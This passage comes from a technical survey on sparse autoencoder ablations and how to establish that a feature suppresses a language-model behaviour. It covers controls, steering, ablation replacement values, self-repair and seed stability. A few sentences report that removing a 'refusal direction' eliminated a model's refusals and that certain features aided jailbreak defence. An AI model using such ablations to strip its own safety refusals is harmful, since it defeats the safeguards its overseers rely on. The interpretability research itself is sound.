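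The shift varied widely between SAEs. It was positive in only 16 of the 30 SAEs for the final model and in 19 of the 30 for the earlier version. The reported t-value of 3.77 implies a standard deviation of about 0.42 between SAEs, which is larger than the average effect. An SAE reliably contains a feature that identifies sensitive questions, but removing that feature raises the metric only about half the time. The training data may be partly responsible, because each SAE had at most 1,000 activation vectors to learn 8,192 features from.

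The metric is the average digit that the model would choose on the answer scale. Zahraei and colleagues calculated it by applying the unembedding matrix directly to the activations at layer 17, which leaves out everything that later layers do. The metric doesn't measure refusals or accuracy either, since a higher digit is just a different answer. Zahraei and colleagues say that the feature remains a candidate correlate for this reason.

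Two of the controls are weaker than they look. In the first, ablating the feature had no effect on benign questions in any of the 60 SAEs, but zero ablation never has an effect where a feature is inactive. The second compared the feature with 50 random features and found that its effect was 36.9 standard deviations from theirs. This comparison used a different metric and an SAE from a different starting point, so it is weak evidence for the size of the main effect. The random features also weren't matched to the feature by how often they are active on the sensitive questions. Only 32 of 8,192 features are active at a time, so most random features would be inactive on those questions, and ablating them would change nothing.

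The result didn't carry over to other models. The shift was close to zero in two OLMo-3 models, and positive but not statistically significant in Llama-3.1-8B. Zahraei and colleagues tried only five SAEs per model here, so they could have missed a small effect.

They have stronger evidence that something blocks answers, but it doesn't involve the SAE feature. For Tulu, they took 48 pairs of countries for which the model answered a question about one country and declined the same question about the other. Copying activations from the answered case into the declined case produced an answer in 42 pairs, while copying them the other way produced a refusal in 7. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding more of a "refusal direction" raised the refusal rate from 0% to 100%, with 20 questions tested at each strength. Removing that direction from Tulu at layer 17 eliminated every refusal, but removing random directions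 at the same layer eliminated 88% of them. The evidence for the veto feature itself is that removing it shifts a metric on average, which doesn't identify what the feature acts on or the path through which it acts.

### A network trained to suppress one output

Whether a model has lost some knowledge or only stopped expressing it is easier to study in a network small enough to trace completely. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, built one with 16 input properties, each present 10% of the time, and squeezed them into a hidden vector $h$ of four dimensions:

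$$h = Ex, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + b)$$

The network learns to reconstruct its input. In the main experiments, two of the properties, A and B, point in exactly opposite directions in the hidden space, so deleting B's direction also deletes A's. When Samanta and colleagues did this, the error on A rose from 0.020 to 0.046.

They then continued training with an extra penalty on the output for B, while keeping the encoder E fixed. The error on A didn't change, but B's output fell almost to zero. For an input that contains only B, with strength m, the value that enters the ReLU is

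$$z_B = q_B\, m + b_B$$

where $q_B$ is the strength with which B raises its own output and $b_B$ is the bias. In all 100 networks, $q_B$ was still positive after suppression. The network still computed a useful signal for B, but the bias held it below the ReLU's threshold.

They confirmed this by restoring only the old bias. They measured detection by the probability that a random input with B scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. Restoring the bias raised this probability from 0.505 to 0.815, compared with about 0.85 before suppression. Taking the absolute value of the suppressed signal also increased the output, but lowered the probability to 0.159 because the network now responded more strongly to A than to B. A larger output after an intervention is therefore not enough to show that the original behaviour has returned.

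This network suppresses B by the direct route, but no feature does the suppressing. With the encoder fixed, the hidden vectors are the same before and after, so an SAE trained on them would find nothing new. There is an apparent suppressor, however. Because A and B point in opposite directions, the signal for B when both are present is

$$z_B = q_B\,(x_B - x_A) + b_B$$

leaving out the other properties. Ablating A would raise it by $q_B x_A$, so A has a negative contribution to B's signal. This comes from the way the two share a dimension, and it would be there without any training to suppress B.

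When training can also alter the encoder, B's direction shrinks from a length of 0.2 to about 0.002, and restoring the bias no longer helps. To find the cause, Samanta and colleagues started from the suppressed networks and trained them with a loss on only the other 15 outputs. B's direction shrank just as much. When they repeated the training with B absent from every input, its length didn't change. B occurs independently of the other properties, so its presence in the shared space only disturbs their reconstruction, and training removes the disturbance by weakening B.

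Even then, a flexible classifier could detect B from the hidden vector with a score of 0.718, down from 0.931 before suppression. Adding a little noise reduced the score to chance. These are synthetic networks whose properties are known in advance, and Samanta and colleagues don't claim that language models suppress knowledge in the same way.

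## Are there features that hold back abstract processing?

The suppressors described so far act on particular outputs, such as a name, an answer or a refusal. Some features might instead hold back a whole kind of processing. An "anti-abstract gating feature" would be active on a task and keep an abstract pathway from taking effect, so removing it would improve performance on tasks that need abstraction. The term doesn't seem to be established in the literature, and the idea is a hypothesis because there appears to be no published demonstration of such a feature.

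A feature could contribute negatively on an abstract task by directly lowering the logit of the right answer, so a negative contribution alone does not show that the feature holds back abstract processing.

A gate of this kind could help a model quote a sentence or copy a variable name exactly, since a pathway that works with meanings might supply a synonym instead. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) gives evidence of separate pathways for exact words and for meanings, although they run through attention heads, not SAE features. Token induction heads copy text word for word, while concept induction heads copy its meaning. Removing the concept heads lowers accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but not on literal copying. Removing 32 token induction heads from Llama-2-7B makes the model paraphrase a sentence instead of copying it exactly.

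Removing a gate would explain this result, but so would competition between the pathways. If both pathways always run and the literal one has more influence on the output, removing it lets the semantic one determine the output, even though it was never blocked. Removing the token heads also had no effect on tasks the model can solve by meaning, where accuracy should have risen if those heads had been blocking the semantic pathway.

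### What counts as abstract?

Testing the hypothesis requires a rule for deciding what is abstract, and different rules pick out different features.

The simplest way to identify features related to abstract processing is to compare topics. A researcher writes prompts about abstract subjects, such as justice, and physical ones, such as gravel, and looks for features that are more active on one group. The result depends heavily on wording. If the abstract prompts mention debates and the physical ones mention ingredients, the features may be responding to those words. Topic is also a poor guide to processing, because completing a familiar phrase about justice may need only memory, while working out whether a gravel slope will hold needs general principles.

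Another rule classifies features as reasoning features if they are more active on written-out solutions than on web pages. But written-out solutions also differ from web pages in vocabulary and layout.

Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, propose a measure that needs no labelled prompts. Feature Nonlocality (FNL) measures how widely the tokens that influence a feature's activation are spread over the preceding text. Let $z_a$ be the activation of feature a at the last of T tokens, and $x_t$ the embedding of the token at position t. The influence of position t, and its share of the total, are

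$$J_a(t) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial z_a}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert^2, \qquad p_a(t) = \frac{J_a(t)}{\sum_{t'} J_a(t')}$$

The nonlocality is the entropy of these shares, averaged over texts that strongly activate the feature:

$$H_a = -\sum_t p_a(t)\,\log_2 p_a(t)$$

The score is 0 bits if all the influence comes from one token, 3 bits if it comes equally from 8 tokens, and 7 bits if it comes equally from 128, the usual window in the experiments. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature for the name Robert scored about 1.0 bits and a feature for expressions of uncertainty scored about 5.1.

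Three invented features show how far the rules can disagree:

| Feature responds to | Abstract topic? | More active on reasoning text? | High nonlocality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "justice" | Yes | No | No |
| The word "wait" in worked solutions | No | Yes | No |
| Recipes, recognised from many scattered words | No | No | Yes |

Real features show similar disagreements. A feature labelled as responding to medical procedures had a median nonlocality of 5.3 bits, slightly above the uncertainty feature. Three other features with nearly the same label as the uncertainty feature scored between 1.4 and 3.4. Lin and colleagues therefore present FNL as a correlate of abstractness. It directly measures how much context a feature draws on.

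Abstraction can also be a property of a whole representation. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) links it to how well a linear probe generalises. Locally removing a nonlinearity from transformers made the representations of all 18 bilingual concepts more abstract by the paper's measure, although probe accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average. The nonlinearity is a general step in the computation, and the result shows no sign of a specific feature that holds back abstraction.

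### Reasoning features that follow surface words

The reasoning rule has had the most thorough test. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, compared SAE activations on reasoning texts and ordinary web text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose activations differed most, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d). They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active, although the tokens should have had little effect on a feature that tracked reasoning.

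That range includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the 14 combinations that used the main models, between 23% and 66% of features had a large effect (at least 0.8). Effects were also measured against unmodified ordinary text, so even a large effect doesn't mean that the feature became as active as it is on reasoning.

Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the features that had passed this test. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to propose what each feature responded to and then try to write two kinds of counterexample. One was ordinary text that activated the feature to more than half its maximum on the reasoning samples. The other was a paraphrase of a reasoning text that kept the meaning but brought the activation below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are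 given".

Perhaps few features of any kind would have met this strict standard, since Gemini had up to ten rounds per feature and could see which tokens activated it. Ma and colleagues also leave open the possibility that some features mix surface cues with aspects of reasoning, or that reasoning is spread over many features.

They offer a simplified explanation of why SAEs might favour surface cues. Suppose that the activation on a reasoning text is

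$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is a random vector spread over $k-1$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1. It stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. With one feature per direction, an SAE-style penalty of strength λ subtracts λ/2 from the size of each component and drops any component smaller than that. The cue is one large component and mostly survives. The varying part consists of many small ones, and the share of its squared length that remains is on average at most

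$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, the cue keeps 80% of its strength. The varying part keeps at most 5.4% of its squared length if spread over 100 directions, and less than 0.01% if spread over 400. The calculation leaves out training, and a real SAE could learn features for common combinations of these directions. But it shows how a method that looks for single features could find the word "wait" and miss the reasoning around it.

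Lin and colleagues repeated the token-insertion test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, and used the results to check FNL. They paired features that responded strongly to inserted tokens with features that didn't. The less responsive feature had the higher nonlocality in 73–84% of pairs, depending on the layer and SAE, against 50% by chance. The two measures agree fairly well, but neither measures abstraction directly.

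An anti-abstract feature could also respond to surface words and still act as a gate. For example, a feature that responds only to an opening quotation mark might well block paraphrasing. The label "anti-abstract" would then describe the feature's effect, which only an intervention could show.

### When wording or format looks like reasoning

Interventions can also mislead, because a change in wording or format can look like a change in reasoning. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They suppressed each of the three features with the highest total activation on their easiest mathematics problems, by 10% to 100%, while the model was writing its reasoning. Suppressing feature 28634 produced longer reasoning with more phrases about the model's own thinking. Counting such phrases would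 make the feature look like a suppressor of reflection, but the extra text was repetitive and carried little information.

Suppressing some features increased signs of self-monitoring and suppressing others reduced them, but suppression always damaged mathematical notation and the box that should contain the final answer. If an automatic grader looks for that box, removing a feature could raise the score by improving the formatting, and the feature could then be mistaken for one that holds back reasoning.

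The steering results of Ma and colleagues may involve a similar problem. They added three of their top-ranked features to Gemma-3-12B, each at twice its maximum activation. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%, depending on the feature. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first two scores are below that, which suggests that steering often prevented the model from giving a valid answer. Those drops may therefore not mean that the features suppress reasoning.

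A feature with no relevant content can still produce a large and useful change in behaviour. Lin and colleagues examined 25 features that an earlier method had selected for defending a model against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its safety training). Twenty-one of them had a nonlocality of zero and were active almost only on the first token of a plain harmful request. Steering with those 21 raised the rate of successful defence against one type of attack from 51% to 91%, while steering with the other four gave 50%. Steering with a random direction of the same strength as the 21 gave 63%.

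### Amplifying features by nonlocality

Lin and colleagues also came close to directly testing whether surface features interfere with reasoning. In the small Llama-based reasoning model, they separately amplified the 20% of features with the highest nonlocality, the 20% with the lowest, and random sets of the same size. If low-nonlocality features held back abstract processing, amplifying them should have lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Instead, accuracy rose by 3.8 points from a baseline of 86.5%, compared with 4.6 points for high-nonlocality features and 3.6 for random ones. Most of the gain therefore had little to do with nonlocality. The advantage of high-nonlocality features over random ones was 1.0 point, with a 90% interval from 0.0 to 2.1.

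The gain didn't carry over to other models. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, none of the reported settings for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B raised accuracy by more than 0.3 points. At layer 20 in Gemma, doubling the 20% of features with the lowest nonlocality reduced accuracy from 44.0% to 38.8%, while doubling the highest 20% reduced it to 42.4% and doubling random features reduced it to 43.7%. Multiplying the lowest 5% by five reduced accuracy to 8.3%, roughly the level of guessing.

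The hypothesis predicts the Gemma result, but a general disruption of the model would also produce it. Each set contained hundreds or thousands of features, so the effect of any single one is unknown. Amplifying the features also doesn't show what would happen without them, which is what the hypothesis is about.

### A test that separates a gate from an additive suppressor

To identify a gate, researchers have to remove the feature and the pathway separately and then together. Suppose that a test of abstract reasoning gives these invented scores:

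| | Abstract pathway intact | Abstract pathway removed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature intact | 50 | 30 |
| Feature removed | 65 | 31 |

Removing the feature adds 15 points and removing the pathway costs 20. If the two effects were additive, removing both would give 50 + 15 − 20 = 45. The score is only 31, so 14 points of the expected gain are missing. This difference is the interaction. Writing Y for the score, F for the feature and P for the pathway, with a minus sign for removal, it is

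$$I = (Y_{-F} - Y) - (Y_{-F,-P} - Y_{-P}) = 15 - 1 = 14$$

If a feature directly lowers the right answer's logit, it should still do so after the pathway is removed, so the interaction should be close to zero on a suitable scale. If the feature instead gates the pathway, removing the feature should give no gain once the pathway is gone.

A large interaction can also arise without a gate. The feature might respond to the pathway's output and counteract it in the logits, much as head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small does with copied tokens. Removing the pathway would then make the feature inactive, so ablating the feature would change nothing. Researchers can rule this out by removing the pathway and showing that the feature stays as active as before.

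Researchers also have to identify the pathway independently of the ablation. If they choose it because it becomes more active when they ablate the feature, they will find increased activity partly because they selected for it. Concept induction heads would be a reasonable candidate, because there is separate evidence that removing them impairs performance on translation and synonym tasks.

### Floor effects and the choice of scale

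Two ablations can appear to interact when measured by accuracy, even if their effects on the logits simply add. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and removing a suppressor always raises the logit difference in favour of the right answer by 1. If the difference starts at 0, the probability of the right answer rises by 23 points, from 50% to 73%. If removing the pathway has already lowered the difference to −3, removing the suppressor raises the probability by only 7 points, from 5% to 12%.

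The invented scores of 30 and 31 could have the same problem. If the test has four options per question, guessing alone scores 25, so both are near chance. Suppose the model knows the answer to a fraction q of the questions and guesses the rest. Its score is then 25 + 75q. If the feature shifts the log-odds of q by a constant amount, an additive suppressor predicts a score of about 35.5 with both removed, rather than 45, and the missing gain shrinks from 14 points to 4.5. On a test with 100 questions, a score of 31 has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the evidence for a gate would be weak.

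A logit difference is a safer metric because it has no floor and direct contributions to it add up, apart from the effects of normalisation. Two ablations can still produce a false interaction, because their effects can combine nonlinearly in later layers even when neither component gates the other. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by repeating all four measurements with matched random controls in place of the feature. They can also repeat the test with a literal copying pathway removed instead of the abstract one. If the feature specifically holds back abstract processing, it should interact much more with the abstract pathway than with the copying pathway.

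Another way to avoid the floor is to freeze the pathway's output at its original values and then remove the feature. Freezing alone leaves the score at 50. Removing a direct suppressor should still raise it to 65, while removing a feature that acts only through the pathway should leave it at 50. This tests whether the effect passes through the pathway, and it works equally well for gating and for ordinary inhibition of a feature within the pathway.

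### What existing studies have tested

There appears to be no published study that makes all four measurements for an SAE feature and an abstract pathway. Several provide parts of the test:

| Study | Intervention | What is missing for the gate test |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Inserted tokens, rewrote texts and amplified three features | Removal of a feature or a pathway |
| Lin and colleagues | Amplified large groups of features | Removal of a single feature, alone and with a pathway |
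| Cheng and colleagues | Suppressed single features during reasoning | Removal of an independently identified pathway |
| *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* | Removed literal and semantic attention heads | An SAE feature that controls the semantic heads |

In their work on refusals, Lindsey and colleagues go further in one respect by also measuring the features their intervention was supposed to inhibit. But declining to answer is a specific behaviour, and nothing in their work equates it with a lack of abstraction.

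## When removing a feature helps, has a suppressor been found?

A feature whose removal raises the target metric is a suppressor by definition, but the rise may be due to chance and not recur on new prompts. It may also be real but depend on how the researcher removed the feature, measured the behaviour or trained the SAE. Such a rise is poor evidence that the feature holds the behaviour back when the model runs normally.

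### The best of many features

Suppose a researcher ablates 1,000 features one at a time and tests the model on the same 500 questions each time. No feature has a systematic effect, but each ablation switches 10% of the answers between right and wrong, equally often in each direction. The change in accuracy has a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. If the changes are independent across features, the best of the 1,000 ablations will still seem to raise accuracy by about 4.6 points.

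The remedy is to choose the feature on one set of prompts and measure its contribution on another. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) shows that a selected result can disappear on new data. Li used two tests of whether a pair of features has the same effect, and selected eight pairs for which the tests gave different results. These pairs had shown the difference on both halves of two separate image sets, but only one of the eight showed it on a third set.

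Removing almost any feature can raise a score slightly, so testing on new prompts does not show whether the effect is specific to the chosen feature. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), ablating 50 random features raised accuracy from 19.1% to 19.2%. Ablating matched random features that are active on the test prompts shows how large such changes usually are. A claim about a whole ranking also needs error control across all the features in it.

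### A higher score for an unrelated reason

A change in format alone could raise a score, as with the boxed answers in the mathematics experiments. A metric that counts certain words can also change because the model has stopped writing sensible text.

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, a small chat model that usually talks about consciousness, meaning and similar ideas when asked an open question such as "what fascinates you?". When they strongly amplified feature 2932, labelled "metaphysical questions", the share of outputs with philosophical vocabulary fell to 1.4%. However, 88.9% of the outputs were word loops or nonsense, so the drop doesn't show that the feature suppresses philosophical talk.

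Milder damage is harder to notice. Common automatic checks look for very short outputs and long runs of repeated words or characters. They found no damage in some settings where lexical diversity, the proportion of distinct words, was about a third of its normal level. The probability that the unmodified model assigns to the text was also misleading, because recycled phrases are easy to predict. A researcher who reports that removing a feature improved a behaviour therefore needs to read some of the outputs, or at least measure their diversity.

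### Strength, combinations and random directions

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's main argument is that steering with one feature at one strength is not enough to establish what the feature does. Their steering grid varies both the strength and the direction, which can be a single feature, several features together or a random direction. At every token, they change the activation vector h to

$$h' = h + c\,\hat d$$

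where $\hat d$ is a decoder direction scaled to length 1 and c is the coefficient. For several features, they add up the scaled directions. A positive c amplifies a feature, and a negative c is what they call suppression.

Feature 26221 in Qwen is labelled "AI self-disclaimer", after sentences such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They steered with it on eight questions about the model's identity, with 96 answers per setting:

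| Coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer (%) | 3.1 | 72.9 | 87.5 | 34.4 | 0 |

Adding the direction and subtracting it both make disclaimers rarer. Someone who tried only one of these would conclude that the feature promotes disclaimers if they had subtracted it, or that it suppresses them if they had added it.

At +500, the model often replaced the disclaimer with a contemplative voice, but only 12 of the 96 answers were free of repeated phrases and reasonably varied in vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering. A feature in Gemma-2-2B-it gave a cleaner result. At a coefficient of −200, disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, the share of answers using a collective "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%, and the text was about as diverse as normal. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features with a rule fixed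 in advance. The rule flagged one feature, which they rejected after reading its outputs. They don't conclude that such switches are rare, because Qwen's text was already deteriorating at the strengths needed to change its style.

Testing features one at a time can also hide what they do together. Three Qwen features, labelled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder", could each be suppressed with a coefficient of −500 without damaging everyday answers, such as a soup recipe or an explanation of how to change a tyre. When the researchers suppressed all three at once, the recipe kept its layout, but meaningless codes replaced some of its content.

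The joint intervention is also larger, because the three directions add up to a vector of length 1.91. To separate size from direction, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared it with interventions that distort the residual stream about as much. They counted outputs with the placeholder codes:

| Intervention | Coefficient | Outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Three features together | −500 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
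| "Philosophy of mind" feature alone | −1000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| 50 random directions | −1000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
| Five other sets of three features | −500 | 0 of 360 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the joint intervention (4.8–18.7%) and the random directions (0.1–0.5%) are far apart, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the codes. The difference between the joint intervention and the single feature is less certain, because their intervals overlap slightly. The five other sets of features never produced codes, but they caused more damage of other kinds, such as loops, than the original three.

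In Gemma, amplifying three features together broke 58.3% of the everyday answers, compared with 1.7% for random directions of the same size. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, suppressing three features together broke 20.8%, but suppressing one feature with equal force broke 12.5%, and the intervals overlap heavily. Feature directions did more damage than random ones in all three models, but the evidence that combining features does something a single feature cannot is weaker.

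All these experiments add or subtract directions rather than ablate features. A coefficient of −500 changes activations even where the feature is inactive, and where the feature is active, it can subtract more than the feature contributed. The results give reason for caution about conclusions drawn from a single steering strength, but they don't establish the sign of any feature's contribution.

### What replaces the missing activation

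A researcher who ablates a feature has to choose a value to replace its activation, even though there seems to be no strength to set. This choice can reverse the direction of the measured effect. In an informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B, zero-ablating one attention head cut an SAE feature's activation by 57%, whereas mean-ablating the same head raised it by 7%. The experiment covered a single layer and ablated a head, not a feature, so we can't infer from it how often the two methods give different results for features.

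Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to compare replacement values. They studied how four language models judge whether a statement is true, using pairs of statements that differ in one fact. Let a neuron have activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner. Replacing a with some value v then gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}$$

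A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged. At 0, its value is the same for both statements, and at −1, it takes the value it had for the other statement.

Suppose the activations are 3 and 1, and the dataset average is 2.2. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0.2, which removes most of the difference, but zero ablation gives −2, which reverses and doubles it. If the activations are 2.1 and 1.9 instead, zero ablation gives −20 and mean ablation gives +2, so mean ablation amplifies the difference it was supposed to remove. Although the researcher uses one method throughout, the size and even the sign of the intervention differ between pairs.

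SAE features are less exposed to this problem because zero is a normal value for them. If a feature has activation 3 on one prompt and 0 on its partner, zero ablation gives a dose of −1 on the first prompt and changes nothing on the second. The ablation therefore sets the feature to a value the model produces on the partner prompt, although other parts of the model may still represent the original prompt.

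A rarely active feature has an average activation close to zero, so zero ablation and mean ablation make nearly the same change wherever the feature is active. Agreement between them is therefore only weak evidence that the feature contributes negatively to the behaviour. Lowering the activation in steps is more informative. If the feature opposes the behaviour in the intact model, a small reduction should raise the behaviour metric a little. A rise that appears only near complete removal may instead be caused by an unusual combination of activations.

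### How later layers respond

Removing one component can change what later components do, and this can reverse the sign of the result. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model with outputs from other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then did more to raise the score of the model's original answer, a response they called the Hydra effect. Late multi-layer perceptrons, which had been lowering that score, also lowered it less.

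Rushing and Nanda measured such compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

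On average, self-repair was incomplete, so removing a useful head still did some harm. But on individual tokens, self-repair sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, and the correct token's logit rose. The head then looks like a suppressor even though its direct effect was to raise that logit, so a negative contribution on a single prompt is weaker evidence of suppression than a negative average over many prompts.

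Some of this compensation involves no later component except normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the factor by which the model divides it before the unembedding falls from S to S′, and everything that remains becomes larger. For a head in the last layer, the change in the correct token's logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

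where ΔDE is the change in direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15 (relative to the vocabulary average), the head contributes 0.2 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head costs about 0.20, but rescaling adds 0.30, so the logit rises by about 0.10. A logit difference is much less sensitive. If it stands at 2.0, the same rescaling adds only 0.04.

Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. S/S′ was above 1 on every such token after zero ablation, on 98.75% after mean ablation and on 90.66% when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text. In another case where only normalisation could respond, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head's direct effect was positive. They recommend either freezing the normalisation factor at its original value or avoiding zero ablation. They estimate that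 normalisation makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, but Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they audited in the true-or-false task. These figures are hard to compare because the studies used different interventions and measures. Neither study ablated SAE features, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

Ahmad and colleagues also question whether later components really react to damage. They varied the dose given to the one or two neurons that carried about half of each model's verdict, then measured the contribution of a later neuron or other direction r to the correct answer. Between doses of −1 and +1, it was close to a straight line:

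$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If the slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, the later direction opposes the upstream signal. Removing that signal also removes the opposition, which looks like repair even though the relation between the two hasn't changed. Of 81 directions tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero after correction for multiple tests, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at held-out doses fairly well.

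Many of these opposing directions are suppressors in the intact model, but their sign can change. The contribution of one neuron in Gemma-2-9B-it went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the upstream signal. The same ablation may therefore have effects of opposite sign in the original model and an already altered one. The evidence comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer, plus a smaller test on GPT-2 Small.

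Removing components jointly can reveal compensation. In the Mary and John task, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing the name movers reduced the correct name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29. Backup heads had raised their contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, while matched random heads hardly changed. Researchers can check an apparent suppressor for compensation by repeating the ablation with the later components frozen. If the metric no longer rises, the improvement came through those components, but the feature could still be inhibiting a later promoter. If it is, the promoter should become more active even when the researcher lowers the feature only slightly.

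### A feature that only one SAE has

A negative contribution can also result from how one SAE happened to divide up the activation vector. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several SAEs on the same activations from different random seeds and ranked each SAE's features by how much zero-ablating them raised the model's loss. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in another seed's SAE, meaning no feature whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with theirs, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

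The cause is a few extremely large activation values, which put most of the variance along one direction v. An SAE can reconstruct the component along v with one feature that points along v, or with several that point partly along v and whose other components cancel. Suppose two features have decoder directions v + q and v − q, and both have activation 1. Their sum is 2v, because the q terms cancel. Ablating the first subtracts v + q from the activation vector, which introduces a −q component that was not there before.

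Delisle and Tan found evidence of this effect in four models. When they removed only the part of each top feature's contribution that lay outside v, they reproduced 88–100% of the average damage from removing the whole feature. Although they measured damage rather than improvement, the same arithmetic could make a feature look like a suppressor. If less q raises the metric, ablating the first feature will raise it, even though the two features together add no q.

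The problem depends on the model, the SAE and the replacement value. In Gemma-2-2B, 87% of the top 50 features had a counterpart. When the SAE used ReLU with a penalty on activations, at least 95% had one in every model. Even in GPT-2, 83% had one when the ranking replaced each activation with other nonzero values of the same feature rather than with zero. For an existing SAE, Delisle and Tan suggest leaving out features whose squared cosine with v is 0.01 or more. This excluded less than 4% of the features in use, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 then had counterparts.

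A similar decoder direction still doesn't guarantee a similar effect, because the two features may be active in different places. Li tested this directly, using SAEs for the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn pictures into vectors. Li matched the features of two SAEs one to one by decoder direction, ablated each feature of a pair separately and compared the changes in the encoder's output. If the changes are δ and δ′, the output error is

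$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

summed over the test images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, so the difference between the two changes can be at most half as large as the first change.

| Encoder and layer | Features per SAE | Matched pairs that pass (of 2,560) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) |
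| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) |

Each row comes from five SAEs with different seeds. In one control, the second SAE had random decoder directions, and none of the 3,200 pairs passed in any row. Another control used SAEs trained on random data with the same covariance as the real activations, and one of 5,120 pairs passed. When Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches, none of the 4,608 pairs passed. A pair is therefore very unlikely to pass by chance, but many well-matched features still fail. At DINOv2 layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs with the most similar directions failed.

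These percentages may not hold for language models. The test also compares changes in the whole output, while a behaviour metric may depend on only a small part of it, so a pair could pass the test and still have opposite signs on that metric. To test a suppressor, a researcher would need to compare the signed contributions across seeds. For example, removing Zahraei and colleagues' "alignment veto" feature raised their metric in only about half the SAEs.

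### The minimum evidence for a suppressor

A researcher who claims that a feature suppresses a behaviour should show at least that:

- Removing the feature raises the metric on prompts that played no part in choosing it, and by more than removing matched controls that are active on the same prompts.
- The outputs remain coherent and show more of the behaviour itself, not just a change in format or vocabulary.
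- The metric already rises when the feature's activation is only partly reduced, and the sign stays the same under mean ablation and with normalisation frozen.
- Removing the matching feature in an SAE trained from another seed also raises the metric.

If only the first condition holds, a researcher can say only that the feature contributes negatively to that metric in that SAE. Meeting all four conditions still doesn't show how the suppression works. To claim that the feature inhibits a particular later feature, the researcher also has to measure the later feature's activation, and to call the original feature a gate, they have to run the interaction test.

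## What do mixed signs do to the claim that a behaviour sits in the top-ranked features?

Researchers usually locate a behaviour in several SAE features rather than one. They score every feature and ablate the k highest-scoring ones together. If the behaviour weakens, they make a ranking-based localisation claim, which is that the behaviour resides in those k features.

The claim that a behaviour sits in the top-ranked features depends on the assumptions that the score measures influence on the behaviour, that the listed features all push the behaviour the same way, and that their separate effects roughly add up. If some listed features promote the behaviour and others suppress it, ablating them together shows only their net effect. Features with large effects can then look unimportant, and ablating a longer list can change the behaviour less than ablating a shorter one.

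### Six features that partly cancel

Suppose that six features contribute to a metric and that their effects add exactly. A researcher ranks them by the size of their contributions, ignoring the signs, and removes them one after another:

| Feature | Contribution | Total drop, removing all in order | Total drop, removing only promoters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | −1.2 | 0.3 | |
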